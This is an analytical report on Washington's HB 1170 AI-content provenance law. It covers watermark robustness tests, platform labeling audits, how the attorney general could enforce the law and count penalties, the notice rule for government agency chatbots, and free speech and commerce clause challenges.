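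Andy Parsons, who works on the C2PA standard at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The audit therefore can't show how often the data was missing and how often a platform had it but didn't tell users.

The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. Indicator reported these results:

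| Platform | Share of AI posts labeled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Some of the remaining failures began with the generator, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains one of them. OpenAI and Google's Gemini used C2PA records, but Meta AI marked its images with a metadata tag that IPTC designed. Instagram recognized some of those images. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, apparently because they didn't check for the tag.

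HB 1170 can improve the provenance data that large generators add, but not what platforms do with it. In the March audit, even the best platforms left a third of the posts unlabeled, although they had promised to label synthetic content.

The audits measured whether labels appeared, not whether they helped people judge what they saw. Indicator mentions that ordinary users struggle to interpret AI labels, but its audit didn't test this. An "AI" label could make people doubt an accurate illustration, and labeling only some posts could make the rest look more reliable than they are. A higher labeling rate therefore doesn't prove that fewer people are fooled.

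### How well watermarks survive edits

The most detailed favorable evidence comes from SynthID's own developers. Gowal and colleagues tested the version for outside partners on 10,000 photographs, applying 30 common changes, including compression, color changes, added noise and rotation. They set the detection threshold to flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake, even after the most severe changes.

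The detector found 99.98% of the watermarks after changes of random strength and 99.72% when each change was at its most severe setting. Its lowest rate was 98.06%, for combinations of severe changes. The best competitor overall, Meta's openly available Watermark Anything, scored 90.62% at random strength and 83.37% at the severe settings. Microsoft's InvisMark scored about 70% and 60%.

These results are excellent, but the team chose which changes to test and trained its system to withstand common edits. The photographs were also only 512 by 512 pixels. The wide gap between systems is probably the more useful finding for HB 1170, because it means a provider can't cite SynthID's scores to show that its own watermark lasts.

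The team also tested whether people could see the watermarks, collecting 10,000 ratings for each system on AI-generated pictures. SynthID added the fewest visible flaws, and StegaStamp, an older system, added the most. StegaStamp withstood noise and compression very well but did badly when pictures were rotated or otherwise changed in shape.

Meta's newer watermark, Content Seal, did much worse in an outside test. Reuters made 40 images with Meta's Muse Image generator and ran them through the company's public checker, which recognized all 40. After Reuters cropped the images to between about a third and a half of their original size, the checker failed to verify 22 of them (55%). Because the sample was so small, the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

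Meta replied that the checker was a preview, and that heavy cropping can destroy a signal that survives common edits. The test did use large crops, but people often crop pictures that heavily just to fit a phone screen or cut out a distracting background.

EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reported that SynthID detection had also failed on a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. This single observation doesn't give a failure rate, but it does show that the near-perfect scores in the developers' test don't extend to every way people share pictures.

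Deliberate removal of a watermark is harder to prevent than accidental damage, because a person can keep trying and may not mind if the picture looks slightly worse. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim instead to make attacks difficult and expensive. According to EBU Spotlight, people have already published tools that they claim can remove SynthID, though their claims aren't evidence that the tools work.

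An attacker could also forge a watermark. A false watermark on a genuine photograph could discredit real evidence of a crime or a disaster. Public checkers may make both kinds of attack easier, though a provider can limit how many files a person can check in a short time.

### What the largest providers embed now

OpenAI began adding C2PA records to its images in 2024. On May 19, 2026, it announced that it was adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and on July 31 it extended them to supported audio. OpenAI says its public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs and looks for both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks. The checker doesn't accept video.

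Google puts SynthID watermarks in all of its AI-generated imagery, according to the DeepMind team. Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. According to 9to5Google, people can check an image's origin in Google Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search, and will later be able to do so in Chrome.

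People can also upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether AI made it. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to answer. It matters whether the answer is based on a detected watermark, because that is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's judgment about visual flaws such as odd-looking hands.

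| Company | Data in its AI content | Public checker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA records and SynthID in images; SynthID in supported audio | Images, audio and PDFs |
| Google | SynthID in images, video and audio; C2PA records in Gemini images | Gemini, Search and Chrome |
| Meta | Content Seal watermark in Muse Image pictures | Images, video and audio |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | C2PA records and watermarks | Images and video, in preview |

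The entries for Meta's and ByteDance's checkers come from EBU Spotlight's summer 2026 survey. Each of the four companies' watermark checks covers only content from that company's own tools. The detection tools in HB 1170's early drafts had the same weakness.

Nvidia's detector instead looks for statistical traces common in AI-generated video, whichever company's system made it. It doesn't need that company's cooperation, but it only estimates whether a video is synthetic and doesn't identify the provider. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version.

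In August 2026, public checkers were still uncommon outside the largest companies. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS surveyed 13 providers, including Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and Suno, after California and the European Union began requiring ways to check AI content. Indicator found no dedicated public checker at seven of them. Only one of the checkers it did find recognized every test image from its own company's generator.

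If a court interprets HB 1170 as requiring some way to read the data, several of these providers may need to provide one before February 2027, unless they use C2PA records.

### Why missing data does not show that content is authentic

A picture with no detectable provenance data may be a genuine photograph, but it may also be AI-generated. It may come from a small generator that HB 1170 doesn't cover, from an open-weight model on someone's own computer, or from a provider that hadn't yet started using watermarks. A screenshot may have lost the data, someone may have removed it, or the viewer may have used the wrong company's checker.

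Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 suspicious pictures, 500 of them AI-generated, and the available checking tools find a signal in 300 of those 500 with no false alarms. Of the 700 pictures with no signal, 200 (29%) are AI-generated. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from proof that the picture is real. If most people who send in fakes have removed the data, a negative result is even weaker evidence.

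When OpenAI's checker finds neither a record nor a watermark, it gives no definite result on whether an OpenAI tool made the image. The absence of both isn't enough to support a "not AI" result.

The absence of an AI watermark doesn't show that a photo is genuine. That evidence has to come from another source, such as a C2PA record signed by the camera. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign one for every photo taken in the built-in camera app, according to 9to5Google. But most genuine photos, including nearly everything in older archives, have no such record, so its absence alone isn't a reason to suspect a photo.

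### Do removable watermarks give a "false sense of security"?

According to the Washington State Legislature's summary of testimony from January 2026, opponents of HB 1170 argued that people can remove or manipulate watermarks, so relying on them would give users "a false sense of security". They added that companies were moving away from the technology. Goldstein-Street (2026), in *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI*, quoted Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association, who said at the hearing that there was "no single reliable way today to detect AI content across formats."

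Supporters answered in the Senate that developers already had the tools. They called the bill "completely technically feasible", according to the Washington State Legislature's summary.

The supporters were right about feasibility. Google was already using SynthID on a very large scale, and OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance introduced or expanded watermarks or public checkers within months of the hearings. These releases contradict the claim that companies were moving away from watermarking.

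The opponents were right that the data isn't permanent. The evidence is strongest for metadata, which all eight platforms in the Washington Post test removed. Whether a watermark lasts depends on the system and the edit, as the difference between SynthID's laboratory scores and the Reuters result for Meta shows. Harris's point about detection across formats also holds, since no public checker covers every provider's images, video and audio. But HB 1170 requires each provider only to make its own content identifiable, so the lack of such a checker isn't evidence that providers can't comply.

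The act is much more likely to help with pictures that people share carelessly, such as an image of a flooded street reposted by strangers who don't know where it came from, than with deliberate deception. A determined deceiver can try to remove the data or choose a generator the law doesn't cover. Some supporters also promised too much when they argued, according to the Senate summary, that the bill would stop bad actors from hiding behind "anonymity of algorithms".

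For those pictures, an imperfect signal is better than none. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. No test shows that watermarks now catch 90% of AI images in circulation, but a lower rate would still help, provided that people don't take the absence of a detected watermark as proof that a picture is real.

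The objection is therefore better as a warning about how checkers present their results than as an argument against embedding the data. It is also a reason not to rely on metadata alone, which HB 1170 permits by treating a C2PA record as durable enough. The act doesn't regulate how a checker words a negative result, so a provider could follow OpenAI's cautious practice or wrongly tell the user that the picture is authentic. Such misleading wording might still be a deceptive practice under the general terms of the Consumer Protection Act.

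## Enforcement, and the notice required of government agencies

The attorney general can sue a provider that violates HB 1170 and seek up to $7,500 per violation under the Consumer Protection Act, without proving that unmarked content harmed or fooled anyone. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for the same mistake could be $7,500 or billions of dollars. The separate notice rule for government agencies carries no penalty.

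### What the state must prove

Section 4 of HB 1170 as enacted lets the attorney general sue in the name of the state or on behalf of its residents ("parens patriae"). In an ordinary Consumer Protection Act case, the state must prove that an act was unfair or deceptive, occurred in trade or commerce, and affects the public interest, as the Washington Court of Appeals explained in *State of Washington v. Living Essentials, LLC* (2019).

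HB 1170 treats every element of a consumer protection claim as established once the attorney general proves a violation of the provenance rules. The court doesn't have to decide whether an unmarked picture of a beach would mislead a reasonable person. The parties would instead argue about questions under the act itself, such as whether the company is a covered provider, whether its system materially altered the picture, and what was commercially and technically reasonable.

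The state doesn't have to prove injury, reliance or intent. Suppose a faulty update stops an image app from attaching provenance data for a weekend. The provider can argue its methods were reasonable, but it can't avoid liability just by showing the failure was an accident. Good faith matters more when the court sets the penalty.

### How an investigation would run

*Chapter 19.86 RCW* lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and oral testimony before filing a lawsuit. This power, usually called a civil investigative demand, is important for HB 1170 because only the provider knows how many monthly users it has, what its watermark tests showed and what adding the data would cost.

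A provider might refuse to hand over its test results by citing section 3 of HB 1170, under which nothing in "this chapter" requires the disclosure of trade secrets. The attorney general has a good argument that section 3 doesn't apply, because the demand comes from the Consumer Protection Act, which is a different chapter. The provider could still ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside.

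Investigations can take years. In a case against CLA, a company that used estate planning to sell annuities to older people, the attorney general issued one demand in 2013 and another in February 2017, then gave notice of a lawsuit that October. The Washington Court of Appeals upheld the judgment against CLA but shared its concern about the delay, which had exposed more consumers to CLA's practices.

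The state could rely on a sample of pictures rather than examine every one. In *State of Washington v. Comcast Cable Communications Management, LLC*, a Washington Court of Appeals case, the state accused Comcast of adding a service plan to customers' accounts without their consent. The state's expert studied recorded sales calls for 1,830 accounts and found no consent in a little over a third of them. The trial court applied the rates from that sample to 86,080 accounts and concluded that Comcast had added the plan to 30,946 of them without consent. Similarly, an investigator could make 2,000 pictures with an image generator, find the share without readable provenance data and apply it to the provider's total output.

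Many cases would probably settle. A company can sign an assurance of discontinuance, a court-approved promise to stop the practice that doesn't count as an admission. Breaking the promise is risky because a court can treat the breach as prima facie evidence of a new violation, which is sufficient unless the company rebuts it. The Washington Court of Appeals did so in *State of Washington v. The Mandatory Poster Agency Inc*, where mailings violated a 2008 assurance.

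### Injunctions, refunds and legal fees

An injunction would often be the most useful remedy, because it can require the provider to start adding the data. A company that violates the injunction faces a further penalty of up to $125,000 under *RCW 19.86.140*.

Courts can also order a company to return money it acquired through a violation. CLA had to restore about $6.2 million in revenue and commissions, and the state didn't have to prove that CLA's violations caused its clients' losses. This remedy fits HB 1170 poorly because people pay an image generator for pictures, and most would have paid the same if the files had contained provenance data. People deceived by an unmarked fake have usually paid the provider nothing. A customer who paid extra for pictures with verifiable origins and didn't get them would have a much better claim to a refund.

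The court may also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs. Living Essentials had to pay the state about $2.1 million in fees and costs, nearly as much as its penalty. The state faces the same risk. After it lost a case against the thrift store chain Savers Value Village, a court ordered it to pay $4.3 million, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Washington AG Ordered to Pay $4.3M in Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (2023). HB 1170 is untested and leaves several terms undefined, which increases this risk, so the attorney general's office may prefer to start with a provider that adds no provenance data.

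### Current penalties and how courts count violations

The $7,500 maximum dates from 2021. Older decisions applied a limit of $2,000, so a court could now impose more than the amounts in them. The attorney general must review the limits every five years, and the next review is due by December 1, 2027, ten months after HB 1170 takes effect.

RCW 19.86.140 also sets an enhanced penalty of $5,000 for unlawful practices that target or affect people based on characteristics such as age, race or national origin. This penalty would rarely apply, because missing provenance data affects everyone who sees a picture. It might apply if a provider omitted the data only in its Spanish-language app. The statute's penalty of three times a company's unlawful gains covers certain antitrust violations, not violations of HB 1170.

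It is less clear how far back the state's claims can go. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SSB 5025* (2021) describes state claims for civil penalties as having no time limit. But the trial court in the Living Essentials case excluded a 2008 press release because it fell outside the limitation period.

A court must impose some penalty for each violation but has discretion over the amount, and the statute sets no minimum. Washington courts have counted violations in several ways:

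| Case | What the court counted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Living Essentials | 21,731 airings of ads in Washington | $100 each |
| Living Essentials | 2,482 bottles with deceptive packaging | $4.29 each, the estimated price |
| Comcast | Monthly charges on 30,946 accounts | $25 each |
| LA Investors | Each mailer the company sent to consumers | Upheld on appeal |

Later decisions cite the LA Investors case (Washington Court of Appeals, 2018) for the rule that there can be more violations than people harmed. In the Comcast case, the trial court counted consumers, but the appeals court held that it should have counted accounts because Comcast needed consent for each one. That raised the penalty from $6,014,700 to $9,283,800 (30,946 accounts × 12 monthly charges × $25). Comcast had collected only about $2.4 million from the plan's telephone customers over the two years at issue.

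The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) adds little on this question. It concerned the state's campaign finance law, and the justices left Meta's penalty in place because no majority agreed on the penalty.

### One mistake, counted three ways

Suppose a portrait app has 1.5 million monthly users, 40,000 of them in Washington. Its provider leaves out provenance data for a month, although adding it would have been cheap and easy. The Washington users make 400,000 portraits that month.

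| Unit | Violations | Total at $25 each | Total at $7,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | $25 | $7,500 |
| Washington user | 40,000 | $1 million | $300 million |
| Portrait made by a Washington user | 400,000 | $10 million | $3 billion |

The law's text best supports counting violations by portrait, because section 2(1) requires provenance data in "any" covered image. The Comcast decision also supports this, since it based the count on what the company's duty applied to.

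The provider would reply that it made one engineering mistake and so committed one violation. That argument is stronger under section 2(2), which requires reasonable methods of protecting the data and doesn't refer to individual files. But it has fared poorly in advertising cases. In the Living Essentials case, the court counted thousands of airings rather than a few advertising campaigns.

Counting users has less support in the text, but a judge might find it easier, especially if the provider kept no record of each picture. The choice may matter less than it seems, because a judge who counts portraits can reach the same $1 million by charging $2.50 for each. The unit mainly determines the maximum penalty. If the whole product counts as one violation, that maximum is $7,500, which wouldn't deter a large company.

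HB 1170 doesn't expressly limit the count to Washington. If users everywhere made portraits at the same rate, the app would have produced 15 million, or $375 million at $25 each. A court would probably count only the Washington portraits, as the Living Essentials court did with ads and bottles.

A $3 billion penalty for this mistake is very unlikely. Judges have considered a company's revenue, good faith and ability to pay, as well as the risk to the public. The federal Constitution also forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offense. Living Essentials argued that its penalty was grossly disproportionate and lost, but that penalty averaged only about $90 per violation. The appeals court observed that the total was high because the company had broken the law more than 24,000 times.

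### The $100,000 figure

A Senate committee draft that the Washington State Legislature did not enact limited penalties for violating an injunction to $100,000. HB 1170 itself does not cap penalties at $100,000 per provider. In February 2026 the Association of Washington Cities told its members that violations by a provider could cost up to $100,000, which was wrong even for the draft.

The difference is large in practice, because an image generator can produce 14 pictures in a minute, and 14 violations at the maximum rate come to $105,000 under the enacted law.

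### Private lawsuits, waivers and time to fix a violation

Only the attorney general can bring a Consumer Protection Act case under section 4, so a person whose face appears in an unmarked deepfake can't use HB 1170 to sue the company that made the generator.

The bar may not cover every private claim about provenance data. Suppose a company advertises that all its pictures have a watermark, and a stock photo agency loses money because they don't. The photo agency could bring an ordinary consumer protection claim over the false advertising, without relying on HB 1170. It would have to prove that the deception injured its business or property, which the state doesn't have to do. The company would argue that the Legislature meant to leave the whole subject to the attorney general. But section 4 limits only actions under that section, and the photo agency would be suing over a false statement.

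Any waiver of the act's provisions is void, so a provider can't avoid its duty through its terms of service or by selling a premium plan in which customers agree to receive unmarked files.

The enacted text has no cure period, so a provider may still owe a penalty even if it fixes a problem the day after the attorney general writes to it. A quick fix could persuade the attorney general not to sue, or a judge to choose a low penalty rate, but the provider has no right to either outcome.

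### No guidance from the attorney general yet

The Washington State Attorney General's Office doesn't appear to have issued guidance on HB 1170. As of November 2026, its AI page listed three reports from the state's AI task force, along with research and meeting records, but no advice for covered providers. The office's July announcement of the task force's final report gives examples of recommendations that lawmakers had enacted, including rules for companion chatbots, but doesn't mention HB 1170 (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2026).

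The office has no express power to make rules, but it could publish its interpretation of the law. A short statement on how to count monthly users would help companies near the threshold.

Providers shouldn't treat the silence as approval. The appeals court rejected CLA's argument that the attorney general had implicitly accepted its business model by investigating for years without objecting. The court also distinguished CLA's case from those where the statute and the available guidance allow more than one reasonable interpretation. A provider that made a careful choice on an open question, such as whether it must offer a tool for reading its watermark, would have a better argument for a low penalty than CLA did.

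It might also argue that the act is too vague to give fair notice. CLA lost that argument because the statute in its case was clear, and the court noted that a law's stated purpose can help clarify what it prohibits. HB 1170 has no statement of purpose. Even so, the argument would be weak for a company that added no provenance data to ordinary AI pictures, since the act plainly covers that case.

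### What enforcement might cost the state

There is no confirmed estimate for the final law. Citizen Portal's *Committee hears bill to require provenance tools, disclosures for certain generative AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a January hearing, attributes these figures to legislative staff:

| Fiscal year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $66,000 | $311,000 |
| 2029 | $130,000 | $623,000 |

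The summary includes a warning that AI makes mistakes, and no official fiscal note confirms the figures. They are at least consistent with each other. The amounts for fiscal year 2028 are about half those for 2029, and the draft under discussion would have started on January 1, 2028, halfway through Washington's 2028 fiscal year. The high estimate was for a scenario with widespread noncompliance and intensive early enforcement.

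That draft had different duties and covered different companies, so the figures are a poor guide to the enacted law's costs, which would also begin earlier, in fiscal year 2027. BillTrack50's *WA HB1170* lists fiscal notes on four versions of the bill. The closest to the final text is a partial note on the Ways and Means amendment, dated March 12, 2026.

If the estimates are roughly right, the office would have little money for a long case against a large AI company. The fee award in the Savers case was about seven times the highest annual estimate.

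### The AI notice for government agencies

Section 6 requires a government agency that offers an AI system "intended to interact with consumers" to tell each consumer, before or during the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. This duty is separate from the provenance rules, which exclude state, local and tribal governments from the definition of covered provider. The notice requirement has no user threshold and includes text-only chatbots, so a small town's website assistant needs a notice.

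The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it can't use a dark pattern, a design that manipulates or misleads people. An agency must give the notice even if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person. Giving a chatbot a robot's name and face is therefore not enough, but a line above the chat box such as "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person" should be.

Section 6 also lets the agency provide the notice through a hyperlink to another page. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement to tell every consumer, since many people won't click. A link labeled "This chat uses AI" would inform even people who never open it, but one labeled "Terms" at the bottom of the page probably wouldn't satisfy the rule, because the label doesn't indicate what the link discloses.

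| Agency tool | Notice required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers permit questions | Yes | It converses directly with residents |
| Phone menu with numbered options and no machine learning | No | It isn't AI under the act's definition |
| Phone line that understands speech and answers in a synthetic voice | Yes | The definition of AI includes speech processing |
| Letter that an employee drafts with AI and then sends | Probably not | The resident is dealing with the employee |
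| Automatic AI replies to residents' emails | Probably | No employee takes part in the exchange |
| AI translation of an agency's web page | Unclear | The resident may only be reading |

The drafters wrote the notice requirement with websites in mind. The notice must be "posted" and "written", but someone calling an agency's phone line can't see a posted notice or follow a link. The sensible approach is to play a short announcement at the start of the call and put the same words beside the phone number on the agency's website.

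Section 6 doesn't define "consumer" or "government agency". A court would probably treat anyone who uses a public service as a consumer, since limiting the term to buyers would exclude much of what governments do. A city might still argue that someone disputing a parking ticket isn't a consumer because they aren't buying anything. The Association of Washington Cities uses the word "customers" and assumes that the rule covers local governments. It is less certain whether the rule also covers courts or tribal governments.

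### How agencies are preparing

So far, there is little public evidence that agencies are preparing. The association told cities they will need notices in place by February 1, 2027. It had taken no position on HB 1170 until a Senate committee added this duty in late February 2026. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a general guide for Washington's local governments, recommends adopting AI policies with clear limits on staff use. The warning about resources from WaTech, the state's technology agency, was about the provenance rules, not the notice.

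Writing the notice should take very little time. Finding every tool that needs one may take longer, because vendors can add AI features to a help desk or phone system that an agency bought years ago. An agency also needs to check that it can change the opening message on a system that a vendor runs.

### The missing definition and the missing penalty

Section 6 gives "artificial intelligence system" the same meaning as in section 1, but section 1 defines only "artificial intelligence" and "generative artificial intelligence". The mistake was in the committee amendment that introduced the notice rule, and neither later Senate amendment fixed it.

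An agency could argue that the duty has no effect without the definition. A court would probably reject that argument and combine the definition of "artificial intelligence" with the ordinary meaning of "system". Using the definition of generative AI instead would be strange, because it covers only images, audio and video. The notice rule would then not cover text chatbots, the most obvious tools for an agency to offer.

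The lack of a penalty is harder to fix by interpretation. Section 4 lets the attorney general enforce "this chapter", but section 6, which requires the notice, goes into a separate chapter with no enforcement provision. So the attorney general can't use section 4 against a city that hides its chatbot's identity, and the ban on waivers doesn't apply to the notice either.

A resident might ask a court to order an agency to comply, but the act provides no procedure for this and no damages. The attorney general's office also represents every state agency, so it is more likely to advise agencies about the notice than to sue them over it. For now, compliance will depend mostly on that advice and on complaints from the public.

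## Legal objections: free speech and federal preemption

The First Amendment is the most serious legal risk to HB 1170, because the act makes companies attach information to pictures, video and sound that can be protected speech. The state has a reasonable defense, but its chances depend heavily on which test a court applies. Federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, is a smaller risk for now. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, and the leading House bill doesn't appear to cover provenance data.

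### The free speech objection, premise by premise

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) testified against the bill in both the House and the Senate. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* explains the group's reasoning in more detail, but it discusses the 2025 version of the bill, which required a detection tool. FIRE argues that provenance data is speech, that the state would force companies to produce it, and that no recognized exception allows the state to do so for nearly all AI-generated media. Opponents told a Senate committee that the data would also be embedded in users' own expression. Legislative staff didn't record who made that point, but it was probably Coleman, since the other two opposing witnesses represented business groups.

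The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) counts opinions, facts and "even just metadata" as speech. The state would have a weak argument if it replied that a hidden watermark is a technical feature, like a serial number. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, the U.S. Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. HB 1170 also requires data that lets users assess where a picture came from, so the state can't easily argue that the data communicates nothing.

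The second premise, compulsion, is mostly right too. OpenAI and Google already add provenance data by choice, but from February 1, 2027 they will no longer be free to stop. The state can answer that it compels very little. The act prescribes no wording, lets the provider choose the method, and requires information only about the provider's own system. Supporters told the Senate committee that the bill was "a disclosure of truthful content" and not a restriction on content, according to the Washington State Legislature's staff report. The disclosure's truthfulness helps the state's case but doesn't settle it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities, although the figures were true.

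To illustrate the third premise, opponents argued that a nutrition label goes on a box of cereal, while this bill would put the government's message "inside user speech". For example, if a cartoonist uses an image generator to mock the governor, the file contains a marker that the state required and the cartoonist may not want.

*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) helps both sides. The Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate, but the ruling didn't let him cover the plate number. Provenance data is closer to the number, because it identifies where a cartoon, for example, came from and expresses no view about it. The cartoonist may also legally delete the data. Because providers don't have to include information about identifiable people, the act doesn't force anonymous critics to reveal themselves.

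FIRE also argues that an AI disclosure might make honest users' work seem deceptive. This objection would be stronger against a mandatory visible label. Under the final act, the hidden data does not change how a cartoon looks, and social networks decide whether to label it.

### Which test a court would apply

Courts judge compelled disclosures under several tests, and the differences between them are large.

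| Test | When it usually applies | What the state must show | Prospects for HB 1170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | Good |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Many other rules on commercial speech | A substantial interest and a reasonably close fit | Uncertain |
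| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means | Poor |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised that losing clients would pay no fee to disclose that those clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. In a 2019 case about cell phone safety notices in Berkeley, the Ninth Circuit extended the test to disclosure requirements that serve substantial government interests other than preventing deception. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Washington.

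HB 1170 fits the factual part of this test well. The question of whether OpenAI's system made a picture of a flooded street usually has a yes or no answer, and OpenAI is well placed to know it. FIRE itself mentions a ruling that let federal regulators require country-of-origin information on meat, and provenance data similarly identifies a picture's origin.

But unlike meat, a generated picture is often speech. FIRE describes the exception as one for speech that "proposes a commercial transaction", which a political cartoon doesn't do. Opponents in the House also said the bill went beyond the legal frameworks for commercial speech, according to the Washington State Legislature's summary. The state would have to persuade a court to focus on the sale of the image service and treat the provenance data as a fact about that service, whatever the customer's picture expresses. The outcome would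 probably depend on whether the court agreed, and *Zauderer*, which concerned advertisements, doesn't answer that question.

A state can lose even when the disclosure it requires is accurate, as California did in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. Washington's law avoids both problems because it only requires providers to identify the output of their own systems.

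The other half of *NIFLA* is a bigger problem for the state. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no license, with detailed rules on type size and languages. The Court found that burden excessive even assuming *Zauderer* applied, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical problem. HB 1170 declares that the practices it covers vitally affect the public interest, but it has no findings about the harm that unmarked AI content causes, so the state's lawyers would have to prove that harm with other evidence.

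Supporters told the Ways and Means Committee about "massive losses from fraud and harms caused by deepfakes". Consumer Reports' *CR submits testimony on Washington's AI content identification bill, HB 1170* also describes fraud and misinformation as growing problems for consumers. These general statements identify a real interest, but a court applying a stricter test than *Zauderer* would also want evidence that provenance data reduces the harm. Platform audits that found many AI posts without labels would help the challenger.

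The act would find it very hard to survive strict scrutiny. FIRE argues that laws against fraud and defamation already punish harmful deception, and a challenger would present them as a less restrictive alternative. The state could respond that those laws help only after somebody has identified a fake and found the person behind it, whereas provenance data can help beforehand. That is a good policy argument, but the act covers even cartoons of imaginary creatures, and strict scrutiny would also require the state to rule out narrower options, such as a duty limited to realistic images of real people.

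### Two California rulings

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a California law that required social media companies to publish and report information about how they moderate content. The court treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that California had an interest in transparency but held that the reporting rules were likely unconstitutional.

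Like HB 1170, this ruling involved a technology company disclosing facts about its own service. It means Washington can't call a disclosure commercial speech merely because a business has to make it. But California required companies to explain whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, which involves contested political judgments that a marker identifying an image generator does not.

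The other ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta*, concerned a California law on deceptive election content. A satirist who made AI parodies of politicians sued, and in October 2024 a federal trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of the law. The judge struck it down in August 2025. The California law is much less like HB 1170, because it regulated what people could distribute about candidates and let others sue them over it. HB 1170 applies to the toolmaker, whatever the picture shows, and a user can't violate its provenance rules.

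The part of *Kohls* that bears on provenance concerns labels. California allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen in the satirist's video. The judge considered that an unreasonable burden on the parody. The October order left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content. A hidden watermark interferes with a parody far less than either kind of disclosure.

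### What hidden data and the Senate's changes do for the defense

The Senate made the law easier to defend by removing the detection tool, the visible label option, the license rule and the list of required facts. The reasonableness limits also help the law meet *Zauderer*'s rule against undue burdens, because a provider facing an excessive cost can raise that in its defense under the act itself.

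FIRE's claim that HB 1170 "requires" nearly all AI media to bear a digital disclaimer is less accurate now than it was in 2025, because the final act excludes business-to-business uses.

The act's exclusions also weaken the state's case under strict scrutiny, because a challenger can argue that a state with a compelling interest in fighting deception wouldn't exempt so much of it. For instance, a fake from a corporate account can go unmarked, while a parent's birthday card needs provenance data. Hidden data burdens speech less than a label does, but it also informs fewer people, so the state would have more trouble proving that the law works. On balance, the changes help the state, since they improve its position most under the lenient test, where it has a realistic chance of winning.

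In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a challenger who asks a court to strike down an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. HB 1170 covers product photos and synthetic advertising voices as well as political cartoons, so such a challenger would have to address ordinary commercial uses too. A suit over one kind of expression would be easier to win but would leave most of the law in force.

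It is also unclear who would sue. The Washington Technology Industry Association and TechNet both testified in favor of the rewritten bill, and a large provider that already marks its images would gain little by challenging the law. A user could object to the watermark in their own work but would first have to show that the provider added it because of the law, which would be hard if the provider was adding the same watermark before the law took effect.

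### One state regulating a national product

An image generator usually works the same way in every state, so one state's rule can change the product for everyone. AFTF, which wants a federal framework for AI, made this argument about California's similar law, writing that the state's statutes "shape national practices". In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026), Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned about "a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

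The constitutional version of this objection rests on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of the suit, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

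*Ross* supports Washington's position because HB 1170 treats local and out-of-state companies alike. A company that wants Washington customers generally has to follow Washington law. HB 1170 isn't unconstitutional just because OpenAI might find it simpler to mark its generated pictures nationwide.

The California law at issue in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross regulated only pork sales inside California. HB 1170, read literally, also covers a picture that someone in Ohio makes and never sends anywhere. A provider could argue that Washington is directly regulating a transaction with no connection to the state, which the Court distinguished from what California did. Washington could avoid most of this problem by enforcing the act only for content made or seen in the state, and a court could adopt that reading to avoid a constitutional conflict.

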